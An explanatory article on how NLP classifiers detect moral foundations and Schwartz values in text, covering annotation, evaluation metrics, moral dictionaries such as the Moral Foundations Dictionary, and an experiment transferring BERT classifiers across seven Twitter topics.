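# Detecting moral values in text: what classifiers of moral language and of the values behind arguments learn

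## Moral language, theories of values, and how text classifiers are trained and scored

Detecting moral values in text is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. A program labels a piece of writing, such as a tweet, a newspaper sentence or a short argument, using a fixed list of moral concerns or human values. The lists come from psychology, and the programs learn to apply them from examples that people have labelled. Social scientists want such programs to track moral language through far more text than anyone could read. Some computer scientists want AI systems to recognise the values behind what people write, and others hope to rank social media posts by the values they express.

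Mentioning a value, relying on it in an argument, and personally holding it are different things that are easily confused. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) gives the example argument that social media is good for us because it makes life much easier, even if it makes people less polite. This argument mentions politeness, but it relies on the value of a comfortable life, which it never names. An easier life counts in favour of social media only for someone who thinks comfort worth having, and the argument as a whole succeeds only with someone who ranks comfort above politeness. We can't tell from the text whether its author holds either value, in the sense of actually giving it weight. Most of the arguments that Kiesel and colleagues collected came from crowdworkers who wrote one argument for and one against the same topic.

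An argument can also rely on values without mentioning any. For example, the argument that anyone who commits a crime should be prosecuted, whatever drove them to it, depends on caring about proper behaviour or a safe country.

Moral rhetoric is language that appeals to a moral concern, whether or not the writer shares it. A held value is one that a person actually gives weight to. Annotators, who label the examples, normally see only the text, so a classifier trained on their labels can learn what readers think a text mentions or an argument relies on. To study whether language also reveals held values, researchers compare what people write with how they answer questionnaires.

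### Moral Foundations Theory

Much of the work on moral rhetoric takes its labels from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) sets it out at length. Haidt and Joseph looked for concerns that are found in moral codes around the world and have an evolutionary explanation. They compared these concerns to the tongue's five kinds of taste receptor, which the world's many cuisines all have to please. They identified five foundations, each with a virtue and a vice. The table combines short definitions from *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (Liscio, Dondera and colleagues, 2022) with the evolutionary account from Graham and colleagues.

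| Foundation | Concern | Ancestral problem | Modern triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | Caring for others and not hurting them | Protecting children | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters |
| Fairness/cheating | Fairness and equality; not exploiting others | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines |
| Loyalty/betrayal | Putting one's own group first | Forming cohesive coalitions | Sports teams, nations |
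| Authority/subversion | Respect for authority and tradition | Getting on within hierarchies | Bosses, respected professionals |
| Purity/degradation (also called sanctity) | Keeping sacred things uncorrupted | Avoiding infectious disease | Immigration, sexual conduct that people regard as deviant |

The theory makes four claims: evolution supplies a "first draft" of the moral mind, culture revises that draft, moral judgments usually come as quick intuitions with reasons following afterwards, and morality has more than one foundation. Graham and colleagues mean the theory to describe how people moralise. When the psychologist John Jost objected that calling loyalty, authority and sanctity "moral" could lend respectability to jingoism or blind obedience, they admitted that some of their earlier writing had blurred the line between describing and endorsing.

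The list of foundations has never been final. In 2007 the theory's proponents offered $1,000 to anyone who could establish a further foundation or eliminate an existing one. Nobody won the full prize, but Jost received half of it for proposing liberty/oppression. Haidt suggested liberty as a sixth foundation in 2012, and it remains a candidate. A firmer change came in 2023, when Atari, Haidt and colleagues used data from 25 populations to split fairness in two in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). The two parts are equality, which concerns equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which concerns rewards that match merit or contribution, and a person can care about both. In datasets with the older labels, a complaint about unequal pay and a complaint about idlers living off hard workers would both count as fairness/cheating.

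The most persistent criticism is that all of morality comes down to harm. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) give the example of a man who intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried. Readers condemn him without knowing what the invented verb means, because they perceive an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. On this view, conservatives moralise chastity because they see harm in its violation, and the foundations only name varieties of value, as genres name varieties of music. Graham and colleagues reply that this stretches "harm" to cover anything people think is bad. They also point to findings that a single harm process does not obviously explain, such as that incidental disgust makes moral judgments harsher, and that intent matters a lot when people judge an assault but much less when they judge incest. Schein and Gray answer that participants do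 perceive harm in the supposedly harmless acts that researchers devise.

That dispute continues. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, conclude that perceptions of harm are the common theme behind differing cultural values. Womick, Kubin and colleagues, in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, report twelve studies in which beliefs about who is especially vulnerable usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than moral foundations did. The dispute matters less for text classifiers, which need annotators to apply the labels consistently but don't need each label to match a separate mental system. The harm theory does give one reason to worry about consistency, because if people perceive harm behind violations of loyalty and purity too, annotators may well apply the harm label to all of them.

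Other critics accept that there are several foundations but object to the list. Behavioral Scientist's *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory* faults the theory for resting on no explicit theory of cooperation and for omitting kin altruism, reciprocal altruism, competitive altruism and respect for prior possession. The criticism seems overstated for the first two, since Graham and colleagues cite kin selection as a basis for care and reciprocal altruism as the basis for fairness. Ownership is missing, and they concede that it is a good candidate. They answer the charge that the list is arbitrary with five criteria. A foundation should be common in judgments of third parties, trigger automatic feelings, be culturally widespread, show signs of innate preparation and have an evolutionary model behind it. In 2013 they acknowledged that purity did not yet meet the fourth criterion, because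 nobody had shown it in infants or other primates.

Atari and colleagues review evidence that the original questionnaire did not yield comparable scores across 27 countries, that Iranians and Americans respond to its items in different patterns, and that British answers fit two factors, compassion and traditionalism, better than five. But Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory*, found the five factors stable across 30 societies. Atari and colleagues object that this analysis sorted societies into just two groups, WEIRD and non-WEIRD. They developed a new questionnaire with six foundations, which performed well in 19 populations. These findings bear most directly on held values, which the questionnaires measure.

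### Schwartz's circle of values

Work on the values behind arguments mostly uses a different theory, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He defines values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" for a person or group (quoted in *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025). "Trans-situational" means that a value such as security matters across situations, unlike a passing want such as thirst. The relative importance of values matters because, as Schwartz explains in *Understanding values*, nearly any action serves some values at the expense of others, and the trade-off among them guides behaviour. The theory covers more than morality in the ordinary sense, since it also counts pleasure and personal success as values.

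Schwartz's original version has ten values, which he arranges in a circle. Neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. The ten fall into four higher-order groups, which form two opposed pairs:

- Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) lies opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition).
- Self-enhancement (power, achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence).

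Hedonism sits between openness to change and self-enhancement and shares elements of both. The original study drew on 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. In 2012, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues expanded the list to 19 values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*. They split several of the old values, such as self-direction, which became self-direction in thought and in action, and added face (concern for one's public image) and humility. They said they did this because researchers had largely ignored the theory's central assumption that values form a continuum.

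If values shade into one another as colours do, a list of ten is no more correct than a list of 19. Schwartz and colleagues can accept this, since they defend the finer division by its explanatory power, and people get by with colour words despite the same problem. But annotators will struggle with text near the border between two values, which is a real difficulty for anyone who wants clean labels. Schwartz's list does seem fairly complete. When Kiesel and colleagues merged it with three other inventories to make a list of 54 values, only two of their additions, being logical and having an objective view, had no direct link to the universal needs from which Schwartz derived his categories.

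A more serious problem for work on text is that opposing values appear together. Most of the arguments that Kiesel and colleagues collected appealed both to values with a personal focus and to values with a social focus. This is consistent with Schwartz's theory, which holds that people pursue competing values through different acts and at different times. His circle describes people's priorities, and a writer who wants to persuade has good reason to appeal to several values at once. But one cannot simply assume that the values in a text will follow the circle. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, tried using the hierarchy as a strict filter, so that a program first chose broad groups and then considered only the values inside them. The filter did not reliably improve detection of the 19 values, partly because a program that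 chooses the wrong group can no longer find the right value.

### From human labels to a trained program

To build a classifier, researchers first ask several annotators to mark every label that applies to each text. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, about 35,000 tweets used by Liscio and colleagues, has eleven labels: the five virtues, the five vices and "nonmoral". Virtues and vices have separate labels because a tweet can be about caring for one's children without involving harm. A tweet can also have more than one label. For example, one about whether sexism or racism is the worse oppression is labeled both harm and cheating.

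Annotators disagree, so researchers usually combine their answers into one label. In the Twitter corpus, each tweet received any label that a majority of its annotators chose, and was labelled "nonmoral" if no label won a majority. "Nonmoral" therefore covers both tweets in which annotators saw nothing moral and tweets in which they saw different moral values. Kiesel and colleagues instead used software that estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights the answers accordingly.

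Krippendorff's alpha measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance), so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The correction for chance matters for rare labels. If annotators apply a label to 18% of texts, two answers drawn at random would differ about 30% of the time (2 × 0.18 × 0.82). If the annotators actually differ on 15% of texts, they agree on 85%, but alpha is only about 0.49. For a label that applies to half of all texts, the same 85% agreement would give an alpha of 0.70. Kiesel and colleagues also report an average alpha of 0.49 for their values.

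Most early neural classifiers of values start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned general patterns of language by predicting missing words in a large body of text, and fine-tuning continues its training on the labelled examples. BERT turns a text into a long list of numbers, and a new final layer uses them to compute a score between 0 and 1 for each label. The scores are independent, so the program can give a text several labels or none, which makes it a multi-label classifier. The training procedure compares each score *s* with the aggregated label. A common penalty is −log *s* if the label applies and −log(1 − *s*) if it does not, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty and goes through the whole set of examples repeatedly, 20 times in the work of Kiesel and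 colleagues.

This procedure doesn't use Haidt's or Schwartz's definitions, so a model can learn any pattern that lowers the penalty. If most training tweets about authority contain the word "police", a model can do well by relying on that word, whether or not the tweet appeals to deference.

Researchers turn scores into decisions by setting a threshold, often 0.5, above which the program assigns the label. A threshold of 0.5 is frequently too strict for a rare label, because nearly all the training examples lacked the label and scores stay low even for texts that carry it. A lower threshold finds more of those texts but also produces more false alarms. Researchers choose thresholds on a validation set and measure final performance on a test set, and they use neither set for training. Kiesel and colleagues kept all the American arguments for a given conclusion in the same set, using 60 of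 the 71 conclusions for training, four for validation and seven for testing. This prevented a model from scoring well just by recognising a debate from its training data.

### What the scores mean

Suppose 180 of 1,000 test texts carry a label, and a program assigns the label to 150 texts, 90 of them correctly. Precision is the share of its assignments that are correct, 90/150 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the labelled texts that it finds, 90/180 = 0.50. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

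F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here the F1 is 0.55. Plain accuracy would be a poor guide, since a program that never assigned the label would classify 82% of the texts correctly but have an F1 of zero.

A classifier's F1 on a label should be compared not with zero but with the F1 of a program that assigns the label to every text. That program's recall is 1 and its precision equals the label's frequency *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). With *p* = 0.18, this is 0.36/1.18, or about 0.31, so a classifier with an F1 of 0.35 on such a label does only slightly better than a program that ignores the texts.

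Researchers summarize performance across many labels with macro or micro F1. Macro F1 is the mean of the F1 scores of all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Micro F1 gives frequent labels more weight. Liscio and colleagues define it as a mean weighted by label size, but researchers usually pool all the decisions and compute a single F1 from them. The two scores can differ greatly. In the hate speech part of the Twitter corpus, a program that labels every tweet nonmoral gets a micro F1 of 0.92 and a macro F1 of 0.09.

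Averaging F1 across labels also changes the always-yes baseline. Two labels with frequencies of 0.30 and 0.06 have always-yes scores of 0.46 and 0.11, which average to 0.29. A single label with their mean frequency of 0.18 would score 0.31. Similarly, the 20 value categories in the test data of Kiesel and colleagues have a mean frequency of 0.18, and the always-yes program reaches a macro F1 of 0.28.

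Tuning a classifier's thresholds can change its scores as much as using a better model would. When Yeste and Rosso tuned the thresholds for one pair of broad groups, social focus and personal focus, macro F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.57. A comparison between two classifiers therefore means little if only one had its thresholds tuned.

All of these scores measure agreement with the aggregated label. Epstein and colleagues argue that this label is often the wrong target for values, because readers can disagree without any of them being wrong. Their annotators all agreed that a post about invisible disabilities expressed concern for equality, but split over whether it expressed humility. Scoring against the majority vote would mark a classifier wrong for giving the minority's answer on humility.

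### Domains

A test set normally comes from the same collection as the training texts, so a good score doesn't show how well the program will do in another domain, meaning another topic or kind of source. Liscio and colleagues give the example of safety, which involves speed limits and seat belts in a discussion of driving, but social distancing and face masks in a discussion of COVID-19. A program trained on the driving discussion may have learned to associate safety mostly with seat belts. Researchers call the domain of the training texts the source domain and the new one the target domain.

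The same word can have different moral associations in different sources. Liscio and colleagues suggest that "taxes" may be associated with authority on a libertarian blog and with community on a socialist one. A classifier trained on the libertarian blog would then wrongly associate "taxes" with authority on the socialist blog, and its original test score would not reflect this error.

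## Counting moral words: the Moral Foundations Dictionary and its successors

In the oldest method of detecting moral rhetoric, researchers list words they associate with each moral foundation, and a program counts how often a text uses them. This requires no training. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (2009), Graham, Haidt and Nosek used this method to compare sermons from liberal and conservative churches. They expected liberal preachers to draw mostly on words about care and fairness, and conservative preachers to draw more evenly on all five foundations.

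Jesse Graham and Jonathan Haidt compiled the Moral Foundations Dictionary themselves. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the dictionary and two of its successors, and counted 325 entries in the original. Entries can be word stems, so "venerat" covers "venerated", "venerating" and "veneration". With the stems expanded, the dictionary has 591 words. Each belongs to the virtue or the vice of one of five foundations, or to an eleventh category for general moral terms. Some words count twice, such as "exploit", which is listed under both care and sanctity.

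Researchers can run the dictionary in Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that reports what share of a text's words falls into each category. A loyalty score of 0.05 means one word in twenty is on the loyalty list.

### Where the count goes wrong

This invented sentence has twenty words: "With such compassion, the joint committee took blankets from people sleeping outside in winter, and I will not obey it." Three of them are in the original dictionary: "compassion" under care, "joint" under loyalty and "obey" under authority. The sentence therefore scores 0.05 on each of these foundations and zero on fairness and sanctity.

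All three matches are mistakes. The writer is being sarcastic about compassion, "joint" only describes how the committee is made up, and "not" reverses "obey". A human annotator would probably choose the vices of harm and subversion, but the dictionary count gives the virtues of care and authority. The accusation that the committee took blankets from people sleeping in the cold contains no listed word. If the writer dropped the sarcastic opening, the care score would fall to zero, although the harm would be the same.

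Nguyen and colleagues merge each foundation's virtues and vices and score only the foundation. This method would hide two of the three mistakes because the sentence does concern care and authority, but the count would be right only by chance.

Similar problems turn up in real texts. In *Which party owns which words?* (2012), Haidt looked up how often each US party used certain moral words in Congress. The parties did not differ on "authority", but the recent uses included "a leading authority of Islamic culture", which has nothing to do with deference. Haidt had also tried "respect", which Democrats used more. A reader objected that liberals often call for respect for the dignity of individuals, so Haidt replaced the word with "obedience", which Republicans used more. The replacement is sensible, but it turned a result against the theory into one in its favour. Anyone who compiles a word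 list knowing what the theory predicts faces the temptation to make changes that support it.

Moral appeals without typical moral words are also easy to find. *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (Lin, Hoover and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a tweet about Hurricane Sandy that called for a balance between "individual responsibility and collective obligation". Human annotators saw an appeal to loyalty in it, but neither phrase is typical of loyalty, and Lin and colleagues' trained classifier missed the appeal too.

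### Larger dictionaries and graded words

Later compilers mostly added vocabulary or gave words weights. For the second version of the dictionary, a team led by the psychologist Jeremy Frimer started with typical words for each foundation and searched for similar ones using word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. The team then checked the candidates by hand and kept 2,104 words. According to the software company Provalis Research, the team tested the result on essays of about 100 words, written in answer to set questions, and found higher average validity than for the first version. Such essays are probably an easier test than tweets.

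Some of the new words reflect stereotypes. The second version lists "father" under authority, "mother" under care, "wife" under loyalty and "marry" under sanctity. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Among posts about family, those containing "mother" scored much higher on care than those containing "father", which scored higher on authority. In posts about both family and marriage, every foundation except fairness appeared prominent with the dictionary, but only loyalty did with Mformer, a language model the researchers had fine-tuned on labelled texts. People can hardly describe a quarrel in their marriage without words like "wife" or "mother", so the dictionary's result may largely reflect the topic.

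The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, which Hopp and colleagues published in 2021, takes its words from ordinary readers instead of experts. Each crowdworker highlighted the passages in a news article that expressed one assigned foundation. A word's weight for a foundation is the share of its appearances that those readers highlighted. For example, readers looking for care highlighted "suffer" 32% of the time, so its care weight is 0.32. The dictionary has 3,270 words, each with a weight for all five foundations. A text's score for a foundation is the average weight of the listed words in it.

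This method captures what readers notice, which is an advantage if moral judgments are quick intuitions, as proposed in Moral Foundations Theory. But a neutral word also gains weight if it often appears in highlighted passages. The highest-weighted words for care include "pocket" and "drivers", and those for sanctity include "swamp" and "rigged". The articles date from 2012 to 2017, so "swamp" and "rigged" probably rank high because of coverage of the 2016 US election.

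MoralStrength (2020) expands the original dictionary using WordNet, a database that groups synonyms. Araque, Consoli and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Novel Lexicon for the Moral Foundation of Liberty* that MoralStrength treats each foundation as a scale from vice to virtue and uses crowdworkers' ratings to place each word on it. This lets a strong word count for more than a weak one. The ratings don't help with negation or irony, because a word's rating stays the same in every sentence.

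The dictionaries share little vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues found only 281 words in both the first and second versions, less than half of the first, and almost 90% of the words in the extended dictionary appear in neither. Two researchers who count "loyalty words" in the same texts with different dictionaries may therefore be measuring different things. Wang and Inbar point out that whether ideology was associated with moral language in political texts depended on which dictionary the researcher used.

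### Word lists for liberty

None of these dictionaries covers liberty, the candidate sixth foundation. The first attempt to do so, in 2021, compared Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in Conservapedia, a conservative encyclopedia, and treated the Wikipedia articles as the libertarian side. Araque and colleagues acknowledge this as an obvious limitation. A 2022 lexicon used news sources with different worldviews instead, but nobody had yet tested either list against texts that people had labelled for liberty.

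Araque and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to rate tweets about Black Lives Matter and the 2016 US election on a scale from 1 (liberty) to 9 (oppression). They built several lexicons from these tweets, political forums on Reddit and the two encyclopedias. They used two methods to score a word, one based on how close its embedding is to typical words from each side and the other on the labels of the documents in which it appears. They then merged the lexicons into a single one of 22,391 words.

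Araque and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the merged lexicon's word scores to separate tweets about liberty or oppression from neutral ones, and it did little better than chance. With equal numbers of each kind of tweet, random guessing would get a macro F1 of about 0.50. The classifier got 0.52 on the Black Lives Matter tweets and 0.51 on the election tweets, while a classifier using 10,000 common words without any liberty scores got 0.52 on both. The merged lexicon reached 0.89 at telling Wikipedia from Conservapedia, but the plain word classifier reached 0.88, and a program can succeed at this task by recognising each site's style.

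A classifier trained on the election tweets with the merged lexicon scored only 0.43 on posts about a new topic, vaccination, below both plain word classifiers. Araque and colleagues nevertheless describe the lexicon as performing consistently well on that topic, which seems too generous. The labels may partly explain the low score, because no method compared scored above 0.56 on the tweets.

### Embedding similarity

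Researchers can also use word embeddings to score a text that contains no listed words. They choose a few seed words for each foundation, such as "loyal", "solidarity", "betray" and "traitor" for loyalty, and average their embeddings. They then average the embeddings of all the words in the text. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two averages. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A text about "comrades" can then score on loyalty even if "comrades" is not a seed word.

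This only partly solves the problem. Averaging ignores word order, so "I will obey it, not you" and "I will not obey it, you" get identical scores. It also still misses irony. Most words in the blanket sentence have little to do with morality, and they dilute the few that do. The seed words for each foundation include both virtues and vices, so their average represents a general topic rather than a position on it.

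### Tests against human labels

Nguyen and colleagues compared these methods on a combined collection of 87,135 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments, using nine-tenths for training and the rest for testing. They counted a foundation as present if at least one annotator had marked it. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen text with the label scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC suits dictionaries because it needs no threshold, and word counts have no natural cut-off.

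| Method | AUC, from the worst to the best foundation |
|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 0.54–0.64 |
| Second version | 0.59–0.66 |
| Extended dictionary | 0.59–0.69 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.51–0.59 |
| Simple classifier trained on word frequencies | 0.71–0.78 |
| Simple classifier trained on averaged embeddings | 0.71–0.77 |
| Mformer | 0.83–0.85 |

The classifier trained on word frequencies ignores word order and context, like a dictionary, yet it beats every dictionary on every foundation. Much of the dictionaries' weakness therefore comes from which words they list and how they weight them, rather than from their failures with irony and negation. Researchers have since extracted lexicons from trained classifiers to use their learned weights. The averaged embeddings also work far better with a trained classifier than with seed words, so they must contain information that the comparison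 with seed words misses.

The trained classifiers had an advantage because their training texts came from the same sources as the test texts, so they could learn which topics go with which labels. But the extended dictionary had a similar advantage on the news sentences, which came from the articles its compilers had used, and still did poorly. Mformer also kept its lead on texts from other sources. On 115 short descriptions of bad behaviour, it reached an AUC of 0.95 for authority, compared with 0.69 for the second version of the dictionary. On 29,000 short moral rules, the dictionaries often did little better than chance, while Mformer scored between 0.70 and 0.80.

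MoralStrength does somewhat better than these results might suggest. In *MoralBERT*, Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) tested it on posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook, with separate labels for virtues and vices. Its average F1 was 0.26, compared with about 0.10 for assigning every label to every post. Their best fine-tuned model scored 0.48. The large language model GPT-4, given only a description of each label, scored 0.31 on a slightly different sample. For degradation, MoralStrength scored highest, at 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the fine-tuned model and 0.21 for GPT-4.

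Adding the original dictionary to a trained classifier barely changed its performance in a 2017 test by Lin and colleagues. Their neural network already used word embeddings and background facts from Wikipedia. With the dictionary added, the F1 for each label changed by at most 0.007, sometimes up and sometimes down.

### Why researchers still count words

Dictionaries need no labelled examples, and anyone who runs the same list on the same texts gets the same numbers. Their mistakes are also much easier to trace than a neural network's. When the second version of the dictionary detected authority in a 140-word post about a sister addicted to meth, Nguyen and colleagues could see that the only match was "refuses", in a sentence about her turning down help.

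In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues still described word counting as the most popular method and often the default. Its popularity makes sense because the tools are ready to use. quanteda's *data_dictionary_MFD* (2023) provides the second version of the dictionary for the programming language R, and the GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, supplies scores from the extended dictionary for its articles. Researchers also still use dictionaries to study sermons. *Natural Language Analyses Reveal Religious Niches in 24,479 American Sermons* (2025) combined dictionaries with other methods to compare 4,925 churches, and found that moral foundations and other features varied mostly between individual churches and less between denominations.

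Random errors tend to cancel out when researchers average over thousands of texts, but systematic errors remain. If "father" always counts towards authority, a million posts about fathers will show the same bias as a hundred. Long texts also contain more matches, so researchers need to divide the number of matches by text length.

Differences between liberals and conservatives in their use of moral words have replicated poorly, which is a reason for caution about relying on word counts. *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages?* (Frimer, 2019) repeated the sermon analysis in two religious settings and extended it to politics, the media and organizations. On average, only 30% of the original findings replicated, and the effects were 38 times smaller. Across all the data, conservatives used slightly more authority words (a correlation of 0.05) and somewhat more purity words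 (0.14), but fewer loyalty words, contrary to the theory.

Haidt reports that in the original sermon study, raw counts supported most of the predictions, and all of them held once the researchers read the words in context and counted only the uses that endorsed a foundation. The best use of a dictionary is probably to find passages worth reading. But someone then has to read them, which takes more work than counting words.

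## Moving a classifier between seven Twitter topics: the 2022 transfer experiment

Trained classifiers outperform word lists on texts similar to their training examples, but researchers often want to study a topic that has no labelled texts. Liscio and colleagues tested how well a classifier works on such a topic. They used the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, in which annotators applied the same set of labels to tweets on seven topics. They treated each topic as a domain, trained a classifier on some of the topics and tested it on others.

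### The corpus and its labels

*Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of 35,108 tweets on seven topics. Six are Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray in police custody, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo. The seventh consists of tweets that other researchers had gathered to study hate speech.

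Moral rhetoric is uncommon on Twitter even on topics like these, so a random sample would have contained too few examples. Hoover and colleagues therefore scored tweets by their embedding similarity to seed words for each of the ten virtues and vices. In each topic they took the 500 tweets with the highest scores for each virtue or vice, and added 500 tweets with scores near zero. This made moral rhetoric much more common in the corpus than on Twitter. Because the same method selected the moral tweets in every topic, they probably resemble one another across topics more than they would in a random sample. This should make it easier to move a classifier between topics.

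The annotators were undergraduate research assistants at the University of Southern California. Hoover and colleagues report 13 of them, while Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), who train a model on each annotator's own answers in *Learning Moral Diversity*, count 23. Of the 13, ten described themselves as at least slightly liberal and two as conservative to some degree. On a questionnaire about their own moral foundations, they averaged 3.67 out of 5 for care but 1.46 for purity.

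Hoover and colleagues told the annotators to rely mostly on explicit signals and to avoid guessing what the author meant. Their example is a message that calls everything going on with abortion reprehensible. A secular liberal might write this out of concern for women's rights, which would suggest fairness/cheating, and a conservative Christian might write it out of concern for purity. The annotators normally couldn't tell which kind of author had written a message. They also received a few typical words for each label, such as "solidarity" for loyalty and "law" for authority, so a classifier that relies on these words is partly reproducing the annotators' instructions.

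Each tweet had between three and eight annotators, and more than 99% of tweets had three to five. A label counted as the majority's choice if at least half of the annotators chose it, so two out of four was enough. In the election topic, where most tweets had four annotators, exactly half of the annotators had chosen the label in 61% of the moral labels that came from an even number of annotators.

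The annotators did not agree much. Hoover and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. For all labels combined, kappa ranged from 0.16 for All Lives Matter to 0.38 for Black Lives Matter. Kappa for purity did not exceed 0.28 in any topic. For authority, agreement was slightly worse than chance in the Baltimore and hate-speech topics.

Hoover and colleagues point out that kappa is low partly because the labels are rare. They also report an adjusted kappa, which they take to show reasonably high agreement. But the adjustment in effect assumes that two annotators would agree by chance half the time, however rare the label is. For purity in the hate-speech topic, the adjusted kappa is 0.98 and the ordinary kappa is 0.10. Two annotators gave the same answer about 99% of the time, nearly always because neither marked purity. When one annotator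 marked purity, another agreed only about one time in ten. The ordinary kappa is therefore more informative for anyone who wants to detect purity.

Hoover and colleagues offer a better defence when they say they did not want to force agreement. They argue that moral judgments are subjective and that low consensus can indicate a weak link between a text and a foundation. If so, many of the aggregated labels in this corpus were assigned where there was no clear right answer, and we should not expect any classifier to reproduce them all.

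### Four ways to train the classifier

Liscio and colleagues took each topic in turn as the target and used the other six as the source. For each target they trained four BERT models, 28 in all: one on the source topics only, one on the target topic only, one on the source topics and then on the target (which they call the finetune scenario), and one on all seven topics mixed together. They tested each model on source and target tweets kept out of its training. The table gives averages over the seven choices of target.

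| Training | Macro F1 on target | Micro F1 on target | Macro F1 on source | Micro F1 on source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0.451 | 0.648 | 0.661 | 0.734 |
| Target only | 0.467 | 0.731 | 0.307 | 0.533 |
| Source, then target | 0.542 | 0.742 | 0.549 | 0.662 |
| All topics together | 0.533 | 0.735 | 0.662 | 0.733 |
| No training, always "nonmoral" | 0.056 | 0.460 | 0.059 | 0.459 |

A classifier trained only on the other six topics had almost as high a macro F1 on the target topic (0.451) as one trained on about 4,500 tweets about that topic (0.467), but its micro F1 was clearly lower. The gap was probably smaller on macro F1 because rare labels count for more in that metric. For example, only 40 All Lives Matter tweets have the label betrayal, compared with 1,471 tweets across the other six topics. A classifier trained only on the All Lives Matter tweets can learn that topic's common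 labels well but has few examples of betrayal to learn from.

Always answering "nonmoral" is a very low baseline for macro F1, because it scores zero on ten of the eleven labels. Giving every tweet all eleven labels would do better, with an average of about 0.16 on the target topics, based on the number of tweets with each label. The classifier trained only on the source topics still scores well above this, so at least some of what it learned about moral rhetoric carried over to the target topics.

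How well the source-trained classifier transferred depended heavily on the topic. Its macro F1 was 0.753 on Black Lives Matter, where the annotators had agreed most, but 0.386 on Hurricane Sandy and 0.292 on the Baltimore protests.

Liscio and colleagues also trained classifiers on a single topic and tested them on each of the others. Transfer did not always work best between similar subjects. Classifiers transferred fairly well between Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter, with macro F1 scores of 0.554 and 0.536. But a classifier trained on tweets about the Baltimore protests, which are also close in subject to Black Lives Matter, scored just 0.176 on the Black Lives Matter tweets, the same as giving every tweet every label. A classifier trained on tweets about a hurricane scored 0.372 on the same tweets.

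The likely reason is that the Baltimore tweets contain too few moral examples. About 68% of them are labelled nonmoral, and only 17 tweets are labelled authority and 28 degradation. Source texts with enough examples of every label may therefore be more useful than source texts on a similar subject. The words a classifier relies on in each topic also matter, and a follow-up study, *What Does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (2023), compared them.

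More source topics generally helped, but three gave an average macro F1 of 0.452 on the target, practically the same as six. However, Liscio and colleagues had picked the three that worked best for each target in their single-topic tests, which a researcher with a new, unlabelled topic couldn't do.

### Why a few hundred new tweets are enough

Training on the six source topics and then on 90% of the target tweets gave the best average results on the target, with a macro F1 of 0.542. Liscio and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller shares of the target tweets. They found that a classifier trained first on the source topics needed only 10% of the target tweets (about 500) to match one trained only on target tweets, using 90% of them (about 4,500). Compared with using no target tweets, these 500 raised macro F1 by about 0.06 and micro F1 by about 0.07.

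The result makes sense if topics share much of their moral vocabulary. After training on 30,000 tweets about other subjects, a classifier probably already associates words like "unfair" or "abandon" with suitable labels. It then only needs to learn what is different about the new topic, such as the people and events involved and how common each label is. Without the earlier training, it would have to learn everything from the new tweets, and a tenth of the Hurricane Sandy tweets includes only about six labelled purity, far too few to learn from.

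This supports Hoover and colleagues' earlier advice that users of the corpus label some tweets on their own topic and combine them with the existing ones. Labeling 500 tweets with three annotators each still takes 1,500 readings.

Training first on another topic can also make a classifier worse. A classifier trained on the hate-speech tweets and then on All Lives Matter had a macro F1 of only 0.138 on All Lives Matter, compared with 0.568 for one trained on All Lives Matter alone. For Black Lives Matter, training on the hate-speech tweets first lowered the score from 0.846 to 0.439. Over 90% of the hate-speech tweets are labelled nonmoral, and a classifier that has learned to label every tweet nonmoral seems to be hard to retrain.

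### What the classifier forgot

Training on the target topic improved the classifiers' performance on it but lowered their average macro F1 on the six source topics from 0.661 to 0.549, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) explains that further training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the error on the new task, which is likely to move them away from the values that worked best for the earlier one. Nothing in the procedure penalises mistakes on the old topics, since the old tweets are no longer part of the training.

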